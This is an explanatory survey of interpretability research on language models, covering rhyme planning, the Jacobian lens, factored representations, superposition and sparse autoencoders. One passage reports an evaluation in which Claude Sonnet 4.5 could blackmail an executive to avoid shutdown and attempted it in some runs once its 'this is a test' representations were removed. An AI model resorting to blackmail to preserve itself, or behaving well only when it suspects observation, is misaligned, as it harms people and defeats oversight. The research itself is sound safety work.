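In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a plan for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", following the inserted plan even though the line doesn't rhyme. The 70% figure measures how often the model follows an inserted plan. The researchers found plans that the model had made itself in only about half the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their tool may have missed the plan.

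Other models seem to plan less. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of more than ten sizes. In all three families, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. These results alone would have suggested that all three families plan, but when Ma and Rui replaced activations to test whether the models depended on this information, only Gemma-3-27B did.

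*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a stricter definition, in which a plan must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. For example, they write "an" instead of "a" because they already represent "accountant", and removing that representation changes what they write. With couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* reports that steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) can change the rhyme in many models. Both results can be true, because a model that responds to an inserted plan may not usually make its own.

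### Words a model could say but doesn't

The model writes the planned word "rabbit" a few words later, but some intermediate steps never appear in the output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model can identify the animal as a spider and then write "8" without writing "spider". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such unwritten words in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

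Their tool, the **Jacobian lens** or J-lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction in a layer's activation space. A small push along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", either now or later in the text, averaged over many texts. To find these directions, the researchers measured how a tiny change in the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t shifts the final layer's vector at the same or a later position, t′. They averaged the results over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

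J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying an activation vector by this matrix estimates the vector's usual effect on the final layer. The model's output step then turns the result into a score for every token. Averaging separates a general tendency to make the model output "spider" from effects that occur in only one sentence.

In the question about webs, "spider" scored highly in the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unspoken middle step, similar swaps produced the answer that matched the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

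Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, as you would expect if the model works out the animal first. If the "spider" direction already included a little of "8", so that swapping the animals changed the answer directly, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The successful swaps are evidence of good organisation, since several computations use the same representation, but the method often fails.

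Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can reproduce (usually 25 at most) its **J-space** component. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations but has a disproportionate effect on reasoning, so the size of a signal is a poor guide to how much the network uses it. In 90 prompts that involved an intermediate step, they found a representation of that step without using the J-lens, then split it into two parts. Swapping the J-space part, which made up 10–15% of the representation's variance, changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they stopped it from affecting the J-space.

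The comparison in the paper's title comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processes run separately in the brain and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues think the J-space does a similar job, but they take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey while the work was in progress. The report changed partly in response, as Dehaene and Naccache explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

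To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. In the most extensive version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that required an intermediate step, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Anthropic writes that Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Translation, summarising and sonnet writing also fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written steps seem to replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

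The J-space can also reveal why a model behaved well. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens early on. When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model had often written that the situation looked like a test, but only the intervention showed that this suspicion had helped prevent blackmail. Since the model still refused in most of the altered runs, the suspicion wasn't its only reason for refusing.

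### Counting without number words

Some text breaks every line at about the same width. To continue it, a language model has to track how many characters it has written since the last break, even though its tokens vary in length. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages. The model broke its lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties along the J-lens directions didn't move the break.

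When the model was asked how long a line was, number words did appear in the J-space. For one passage it answered "46", and the same replacement changed its answer to "65". When it was asked for the first letter of the count, the replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S", as in "forty" and "sixty". The model could therefore use a count to break lines without putting it in the J-space, and it moved the count there when a question required it.

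*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), an earlier paper led by Gurnee, describes a form the count might take outside the J-space, as a position along a curve in activation space. A manifold is a curve or surface that may bend through a space with more dimensions. Giving each count from 1 to 80 its own dimension would take 80 dimensions and would not put 46 any closer to 47 than to other counts. A straight line would need only one dimension, but fitting all 80 counts into a limited range would make neighbours hard to tell apart. A curve that winds through a few dimensions can keep neighbours close while leaving more room between them, much like the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers in addition.

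The replacement experiment shows only that line breaking doesn't depend on the number words the J-lens can detect. It doesn't test whether the count lies on a curve.

The researchers got a similar result when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Sonnet 4.5 labeled a Spanish passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to questions about the language almost every time but had little effect on the continuation.

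This kind of split could explain the failures that Mancoridis and colleagues found, in which a model could define a concept but not use it. If naming a language and writing in it depend on different representations, one can fail while the other works. The network wouldn't be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense if both representations came from a common source in an earlier layer, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they do.

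### Keeping independent things apart

Nobody knows everything that Claude ought to represent, so it is hard to say how well organised its representations are. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating its own training data from known parts.

A network might have to predict the next symbol in a stream that gives clues about three hidden dials, each with three settings. It could keep a probability for every combination of settings. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, but the probabilities must add up to 1, so the first 26 determine the last, and the network needs 26 dimensions to store them. Shai and colleagues call this the **joint representation**.

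If the dials are independent, you can keep a separate list of three probabilities for each. Each list also adds up to 1, so it needs only two dimensions, for a total of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. This is the **factored representation**. To get the probability of a combination, you multiply the probabilities of its three settings. For example, if these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the combination has a probability of 0.01.

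For N parts whose hidden states need d₁, d₂, …, d_N numbers each, the two forms need

joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) dimensions

With ten dials of three settings, the joint form needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored form needs 20.

Separate lists lose information if the dials are linked. Suppose two dials with three settings each always match, but you don't know at which setting. Each list gives every setting a probability of 1/3, and multiplying gives all nine combinations a probability of 1/9. But the three matching combinations actually have a probability of 1/3 each, and the other six are impossible. Shai and colleagues prove that the factored form loses nothing when the parts start out independent and are conditionally independent, meaning that each part changes separately given the observed symbol.

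Researchers trained small transformers on data from five hidden processes, each of which took three numbers to describe. They combined the five outputs into a single token with 432 possible values, so nothing in the input showed that there were five parts. Representing the processes jointly would take 242 dimensions, while representing each one separately would take 10 in total. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 by the end.

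The main network was only 120 units wide, which might have forced it to use fewer than the full 242 dimensions, but networks 480 units wide gave similar results. The researchers also varied one process at a time while keeping the others fixed, to see which directions in activation space each process used. These sets of directions overlapped heavily before training and were nearly perpendicular afterwards. Some of this organisation was already present in the table that assigns a vector to each token, which comes before the first layer.

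In a further test, a program replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer can't tell whether a given token is real or random, and this uncertainty links the five processes, so the factored form no longer gives the best predictions. At every noise level tested, the transformers still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed close to 10, while at higher levels they gradually used more dimensions and made better predictions. Recurrent networks also tended to learn the factored form, though less cleanly at some sizes.

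### Is this evidence against entanglement?

Here, a standard form of gradient descent separated independent things, which Kumar and colleagues expect conventional training to leave entangled. It did so without weight decay or any other added pressure towards simplicity, though Freeborn thinks a network needs such pressure to learn a general procedure. Shai and colleagues say their work gives a reason for the "representational optimism" that Kumar and colleagues question.

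The two results contradict each other less than this suggests. The skull network trained on every pixel of one picture, so it gained nothing by treating the two sides alike. Shai and colleagues' transformers read sequences of eight tokens. There are about 10²¹ such sequences, so the transformers had to respond sensibly to ones they had never seen, and tracking five simple processes is a good way to do that. Entanglement may therefore depend more on what helps a network fit its training data than on gradient descent itself.

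The experiments also measure only whether the network stores the five processes in separate directions. A network could do this and still update each process with many local rules, just as Othello-GPT seems to build its single board from many rules. The main tests describe how the activations are arranged without altering them. A stronger test would change the activations along the directions for one process and check that the network's predictions about the other four stay the same.

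Language is also a much harder case than five artificial processes because its parts aren't labelled and many depend on one another. For example, a legal document is more likely than a text message to be formal. Shai and colleagues think large models face strong pressure to factor because a joint representation grows so quickly with the number of parts. That growth makes a complete joint representation implausible, but a network could still represent some parts separately and mix others.

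One experiment gives some direct evidence of separate parts in a language model. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found they could change the operation, the word and the language independently. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. They could also replace "small" with "hot" and get the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt, so the edited model was not in a normal state. The experiment also covers only a very simple sentence.

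### When the explanation is more fluent than the network

A tool that turns activations into words can make a network seem more orderly than it is. The J-lens ranks the vocabulary for any activation, so some words always come out on top, and a reader can pick the ones that make a good story. Gurnee and colleagues say that most lists in the layers they focus on make sense but some don't, and they haven't measured how many don't. The lens also can't name a concept that has no single token, and it doesn't show how the words relate, so a reader can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the network has linked the eight legs to the spider.

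In one example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-lens anyway, and "damn" appeared in 82% of trials. This doesn't establish that the model was annoyed at its own failure, because "damn" also appeared in 30% of trials with a version of the model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, and the researchers didn't show that the failure caused it. They call their interpretation, that the model was monitoring its own thinking, speculative.

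Other tools write whole sentences, which Gurnee and colleagues warn are more likely to include claims that have no basis in the activations. A **natural-language autoencoder**, for example, consists of two language models. The first describes an activation vector in words, and the second rebuilds the vector from that description. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. In principle, this makes the description carry information about the vector, but much of that information may be about the subject of the prompt instead of the steps the network took.

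Competition mathematics problems are a useful test because the steps matter. Descriptions from open-weight autoencoders for Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 often mentioned the answer the model was about to give, but seldom included a coherent route to it. When only a number in the problem changed, all three autoencoders rebuilt the activations less accurately than a simple average over the different versions did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote imitation descriptions from the problems alone. The best of ten imitations let the autoencoder's second model rebuild the activation vector as well as the genuine description did.

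A tool trained to answer questions about activations, but not to rebuild them, wrote more convincing explanations. Given Qwen3's activations from the text of a problem, it reliably produced a clear solution with the right answer. It did this just as often for problems that Qwen3 got badly wrong, so it had apparently recovered the problem from the activations and solved it itself.

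## How many features does a network hold?

The J-lens and similar tools describe one activation at a time, so they can't measure how much a network encodes in total. Counting the units in a layer doesn't help either, because units in a language model are often polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens because a layer can encode more features than it has dimensions, which leaves too few units for each feature to have its own.

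### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of numbers into fewer dimensions and then recover it. Each number stands for a feature. It is zero when the feature is absent and somewhere between 0 and 1 when it is present. The network computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where x is the list, h is the compressed vector and x′ is the recovered list. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction that stands for one feature, and Wᵀh measures how strongly h points along each of these directions. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, and mistakes on important features count for more.

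With five features and two dimensions, which features the network stored depended on how sparse they were, meaning how often they were absent. When all five were always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called **superposition**.

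The pentagon shows what superposition costs. Number the directions 1 to 5 in order and give each a length of 1. Neighbours are 72° apart, so their cosine is 0.31, and the other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the five readings are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The two readings of 0.31 are **interference**, since features 2 and 5 are absent. If b subtracts 0.31 from every reading, ReLU sets them all to zero except feature 1's, which comes out at 0.69. Slightly longer directions would bring it back to 1.

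If features 1 and 3 are both present, the readings are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. After the subtraction and ReLU, the network misses both and outputs only feature 2, which is absent. But if each feature is independently present 10% of the time, two or more appear together in only 8% of inputs, so the network gains more from storing all five than it loses from these mistakes. Without ReLU to filter out the interference, the network never stores more features than it has dimensions.

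The number of features a network stores also depends on how it is trained. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), a toy model tended to represent frequent features better than rare ones, and changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition.

### How many directions fit in a layer?

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. It has room for far more if you allow them to overlap slightly. A standard argument uses random directions. Build each one from d coin flips, with every coordinate either +1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine of two such directions is the average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its being at least ε in size is no more than

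2·exp(−dε²/2)

Among N directions there are fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that overlap too much is less than N²·exp(−dε²/2). This bound equals 1 when

N = exp(dε²/4)

If the expected number of bad pairs is below 1, at least one arrangement has none. So there must be a set of about exp(dε²/4) directions in which every pair has a cosine smaller than ε.

For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this formula guarantees about 28,000 directions if you allow cosines up to 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if you allow 0.2. Doubling the tolerance multiplies that number by about 20 trillion, so a layer's capacity depends on how much interference is acceptable. The formula gives only a lower limit. At a tolerance of 0.05 it guarantees about 13 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones exist.

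A network also has to read the features back, and interference from all the active ones adds up. Suppose 10 million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 300 of them are active at equal strength. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, so the interference on an inactive feature is typically about √300/64, or 0.27, compared with a reading of 1 for an active feature. But roughly a thousand of the inactive features would read 1 or more by chance. Trained networks needn't use random directions, and later layers can filter out some of the noise. Still, the number of directions that fit is a poor estimate of the number of features a network can use.

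### Training a dictionary

If a layer stores features in superposition, a **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) might recover them. An SAE is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers usually call these directions features, but "entries" is a safer name until there is evidence that the network uses them.

An SAE has two parts. For an activation vector x, the encoder decides how active each entry i should be:

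fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each entry's direction dᵢ by this amount and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training sets the encoder weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ, and the constants b and cᵢ to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. Nobody tells the SAE what the entries should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one.

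Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the network. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAEs only on text. When they forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Another entry responded to functions that add two numbers. When they switched it on for a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 instead of 2 as the result for the inputs 1 and 2.

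These experiments show that some entries capture something the model uses, but each of the three dictionaries gives a different count. The last column below is calculated from the other two. An entry counts as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so some dead entries might stand for very rare things.

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead entries | Live entries |
|---|---|---|
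| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it. Templeton and colleagues found that the size with the lowest loss for a given computing budget kept rising as the budget grew, with no plateau like the one Morris and colleagues found for memorisation.

OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 16 million entries on GPT-4 and found ways to keep nearly all the entries alive, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes. *Llama Scope* provides 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, covering every layer, with about 32,000 or 128,000 entries each. Readable entries don't show that a dictionary is the right size, since *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports high interpretability scores even for dictionaries with fewer entries than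 the layer has dimensions.

The number of entries active at once is partly a choice too. It averaged under 300 per token in Claude 3 Sonnet, but many later SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest entries and set the rest to zero. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) lets the number vary with the complexity of the text, from 103 to 394 in one set of examples.

### Why the entries don't match the features

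A larger dictionary often replaces one broad entry with several narrower ones, which is called **feature splitting**. An entry for bridges might split into entries for bridges in travel guides, bridges in engineering reports and one particular bridge. Each split reduces the reconstruction error a little. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one entry for every activation vector in its training data. It would then rebuild each vector perfectly with a single active entry, but would be as uninformative as Block's table of conversations.

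The penalty on activity causes a different problem. Suppose that whenever a network processes text about a spider, it adds an "animal" direction and a "spider" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. An SAE with a separate entry for each direction has to switch both on, for a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the spider entry points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone, with a penalty of √2, about 1.41. The reconstruction is just as good, so training favours the solution with the smaller penalty. The animal entry then stays off for spiders, though it still responds to other animals.

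This is **feature absorption**. It is easy to miss because every text that activates the animal entry does mention an animal. Templeton and colleagues could check that the concept was present when an entry was strongly active, but found it harder to measure how reliably the entry responded when the concept was present.

The same reduction in penalty can make a well-organised network look disorganised. Shai and colleagues' work uses three independent dials with three settings each. If a network represents each dial separately, a dictionary of nine entries, one per setting, would be enough, but three entries would have to be active at a time, for a penalty of 3. A dictionary of 27 entries, one per combination, needs only one active entry, for a penalty of √3, or about 1.73. A large SAE could therefore have an entry for each of the 27 combinations even though the network represents the dials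 separately.

Some features need more than one direction. The networks that add by rotation place numbers on a circle, which takes two dimensions. If an SAE can use only one entry for each point on a circle, four evenly spaced entries leave an error of 71% of the radius at the worst-placed points. Twelve entries reduce this to 26% and a hundred reduce it to 3%, though all three dictionaries describe the same circle. A July 2024 note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread widens the definition of a linear representation to include features with several dimensions, as long as they can be added to other features and scaled in intensity. But an ordinary SAE would still list a circle as many separate entries.

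Even a large dictionary leaves something out. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The unexplained part could matter more than its size suggests, as the small but influential J-space does. Templeton and colleagues also confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found entries for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

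Finally, the result depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that training runs that differ only in their random starting weights produce different lists of features. When two lists differ, at least one of them can't be the true list of the network's features.

### A test with known features

Nobody knows which features Claude 3 Sonnet really has, so we can't tell how many an SAE missed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by making artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, and counted a feature as recovered if any dictionary entry had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

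When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of entries for each activation, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as seems to be true in language models, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

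An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong dictionary. If the same holds for language models, an SAE is most likely to miss rare features, which are the most important ones to include in a count. Korznikov and colleagues think their test was easier than the real problem because its artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones.

### Finding features in an untrained network

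An SAE can also find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then replaced the models' weights with random numbers and trained new SAEs on the randomized models.

To score an entry, Heap and colleagues gave a language model some of the texts that activated it and asked for an explanation. A language model then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts had activated the entry. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's usual vector with fresh random noise. Scores then fell almost to chance, so the test does not always give high scores.

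Why would a random network have readable features? One possible reason is that the text already has them. Suppose the vector entering a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of features, nearly all zero, and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the list z is unchanged. Words are sparse in this sense because any particular word is usually absent. An SAE can therefore find an entry that responds to "bridge" even if the network has learned nothing about bridges. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which effect matters more.

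The entries did differ in a way that the scores didn't capture. In random networks, most entries responded to one token or a few, at every depth. In trained networks, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as you would expect if they stood for more abstract things. Scores also separated trained from random networks better in the smaller models. Heap and colleagues cite other work in which SAEs extracted much more about chess from a trained network than from a random one. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs have found something the network learned, not that SAEs find nothing beyond what a random network contains.

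### What would a fair baseline be?

A fair comparison would keep everything the same except what the network has learned. The random network should have the same design, be given the same text, and have weights about as large as the trained ones. Heap and colleagues' re-randomised networks, whose weights were about that large, resembled the trained networks more closely than Pythia's actual starting weights did. The comparison should also measure something that training ought to add, such as entries that respond to one idea in many different words. A good candidate is the entry for errors in code, which Templeton and colleagues found responded to mistakes in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English.

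The baseline for interventions has to be a random dictionary for the same trained network, not a random network, whose output is meaningless even before the intervention. Korznikov and colleagues compared learned dictionaries with random ones for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one version they fixed the directions of all the entries at random and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another they fixed the encoder weights. In a third they let the directions move but kept their cosine with the random starting points at 0.8 or more.

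The third version nearly matched ordinary SAEs, explaining 79% of the variance compared with their 85%, and scoring 0.88 for interpretability compared with their 0.90. It did at least as well on a test of editing one fact about a city, such as its country, while leaving others unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good results on these measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

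That conclusion is fair, but the third version is less random than it sounds. The Gemma layer studied has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. An entry that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still turn far enough to have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. The stricter versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining about 60% of the variance. On the editing test, fully random directions scored 0.57–0.62, against 0.72–0.74 for an ordinary SAE. Learned directions therefore add something. But a third test picks the single entry that best identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, and in one comparison random directions matched learned ones exactly. With 73,728 entries to choose from, one is likely to fit by luck.

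Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a rejection of the method. As of 2026, there is still no accepted test that a dictionary is correct. In their survey of earlier work, they list poor results on practical tasks, absorption, and sensitivity to random starting weights. They haven't tried their baselines on transcoders, which include the stand-in from the Dallas experiment, so those might do better or worse.

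### Are there discrete features to count?

These failures might come from the method, or there might be no definite list of features to find. The experiments so far can't distinguish these explanations. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data had exactly 3,200 features and most SAEs still missed them, so a search can fail even when the features exist. Heap and colleagues got readable entries from random networks that had learned nothing, so finding such entries doesn't show that a network is built from them.

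The evidence that networks encode some things as directions is strong, and includes the experiments with the Golden Gate Bridge and with the pieces on Othello-GPT's board. A more ambitious claim is that everything a network computes consists of such features, each of which makes sense on its own. Only the more ambitious claim implies that a complete list of features would describe the network.

Elhage and colleagues give some reasons to take the ambitious claim seriously. Most of a network's computation consists of weighted sums, and a unit can read a feature from a direction in one step, so directions are a convenient way to represent features. They suggest that a real network may be a noisy imitation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own unit. If so, the true number of features is the number of units in the larger network. They tentatively define a feature as a property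 that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit to, and they admit that this definition is slightly circular. They also consider defining features as anything people can understand, which would exclude discoveries we haven't made yet, or as any function of the input, which would make the number of features infinite.

One objection is that concepts have no natural size. "Bridge" can be one feature, or hundreds of particular bridges, or a combination of "structure" and "crossing", and nothing guarantees that a network divides the world at any one of these levels. Another objection is that a computation may need internal bookkeeping, such as a count of how many times a program has repeated a step. A network could store such a count as a direction, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it might never guess what it was for.

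The deepest objection is that a system can know something without representing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that some knowledge is tacit, meaning it consists in how the system is disposed to behave. A chess program may choose a move because a long search gave it a better score, even though no part of the program represents why the move is good. A list of Othello-GPT's active features would include the board but perhaps not the rules for updating it, so some of its knowledge may also be tacit.

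The missing London boroughs fit either view. If every piece of knowledge needs its own direction, the SAE failed to find features for about 40% of the boroughs, and a bigger dictionary might include them. If the model can produce a borough's name from a combination of other features, or from the way its weights respond to a question about London, there may be no missing features to find. Researchers could test this by using labelled examples to look for a direction for one of the missing boroughs, then checking whether removing it stops the model from naming that borough but not the others.

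Which view is right matters most to people who hope to make AI safe by listing a model's features and checking each one. The modest claim is enough if they only want to find an example of something worrying, such as a direction that makes a model deceive people. To show that a model contains nothing of the kind, they would need a complete list, and deception would have to appear on it as a feature and not as a by-product of many harmless ones. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading much into that, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone.

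## How many dimensions do the activations occupy?

Researchers can measure how many dimensions a network's activations occupy even if there is no definite list of features to count. A layer with 4,096 units could produce activations that spread through all 4,096 dimensions or that all lie close to a single line. To measure this, researchers run many inputs through the network, collect one activation vector for each, and study the shape of the cloud of points these vectors form. They don't need to train a dictionary or name any features.

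The result is closer to the number of independent ways the activations vary than to the number of features, because superposition lets a layer store more features than it has dimensions.

### Spread along straight directions

Principal component analysis, which Kumar and colleagues applied to the skull networks, also gives the variance along each of the perpendicular directions it finds. These variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the **participation ratio** is

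PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Suppose a layer's activations vary along four directions, with variances of 4, 3, 2 and 1. These add up to 10 and their squares add up to 30, so the participation ratio is 10²/30, or about 3.3. It would be 4 if all four variances were equal, and 1 if the activations varied along only one direction.

The **effective rank** uses entropy instead. Divide each variance by the total to get the shares p = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then compute

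effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The entropy is 1.28, so the effective rank is 3.6. Weak directions count for slightly more here than in the participation ratio.

Neither measure accounts for curvature. Points spread evenly around a circle vary equally from left to right and from top to bottom, so both measures give 2. But a single number, the angle, locates any point on the circle. The **intrinsic dimension** is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie, and for a circle it is 1.

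### Distances to the two nearest neighbours

A popular way to estimate intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, which uses only the distance r₁ from each point to its nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to its second nearest. Call their ratio μ = r₂/r₁. In d dimensions, the volume within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. If points are evenly spread in each small neighbourhood, the chance that the ratio exceeds some number m is therefore

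P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a circle, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. On a flat sheet, half the ratios are above 1.41, and in 20 dimensions half are above only 1.035. There is so much more room slightly further out that the second neighbour is hardly more distant than the first. For n points, the best-fitting dimension is

d = n / Σ ln μᵢ

When the logarithms average 1, the estimate is 1, and when they average 0.05, it is 20.

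In very high dimensions all the ratios are close to 1, which makes the estimate fragile. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) compared estimates from TwoNN and a related method with known dimensions and found that both underestimated the dimension by more as it grew.

### The rise and fall across layers

Early measurements came from image networks. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that one classifier's 512-number vectors had an intrinsic dimension of only 19. When they compressed each vector to 19 numbers, accuracy on 100 kinds of image fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers kept most, but not all, of the useful information.

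Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) measured the dimension of the activations in each layer in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*. The dimension was orders of magnitude smaller than the number of units, and it rose in the early layers and then fell. They didn't find this pattern in untrained networks or in networks trained on random labels. The dimension of the last hidden layer predicted how accurately a network classified new images.

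Transformers show a similar rise and fall. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied ESM-2, which predicts missing parts of protein sequences, and Image GPT, which predicts pixels. In ESM-2 the dimension peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in a model with 35 million parameters and 32 in one with 3 billion. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 at every model size, even though layer width ranged from 480 to 2,560.

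Those low-dimensional layers were the most informative about biology. About 80% of a protein's ten nearest neighbours there belonged to the same superfamily, a group of proteins with a common ancestor, compared with 40% in the last hidden layer, even though the researchers had excluded the protein's closest relatives. In the ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters, the peak appeared within the first 10,000 of 500,000 training steps, and most of the compression after it came between steps 10,000 and 30,000.

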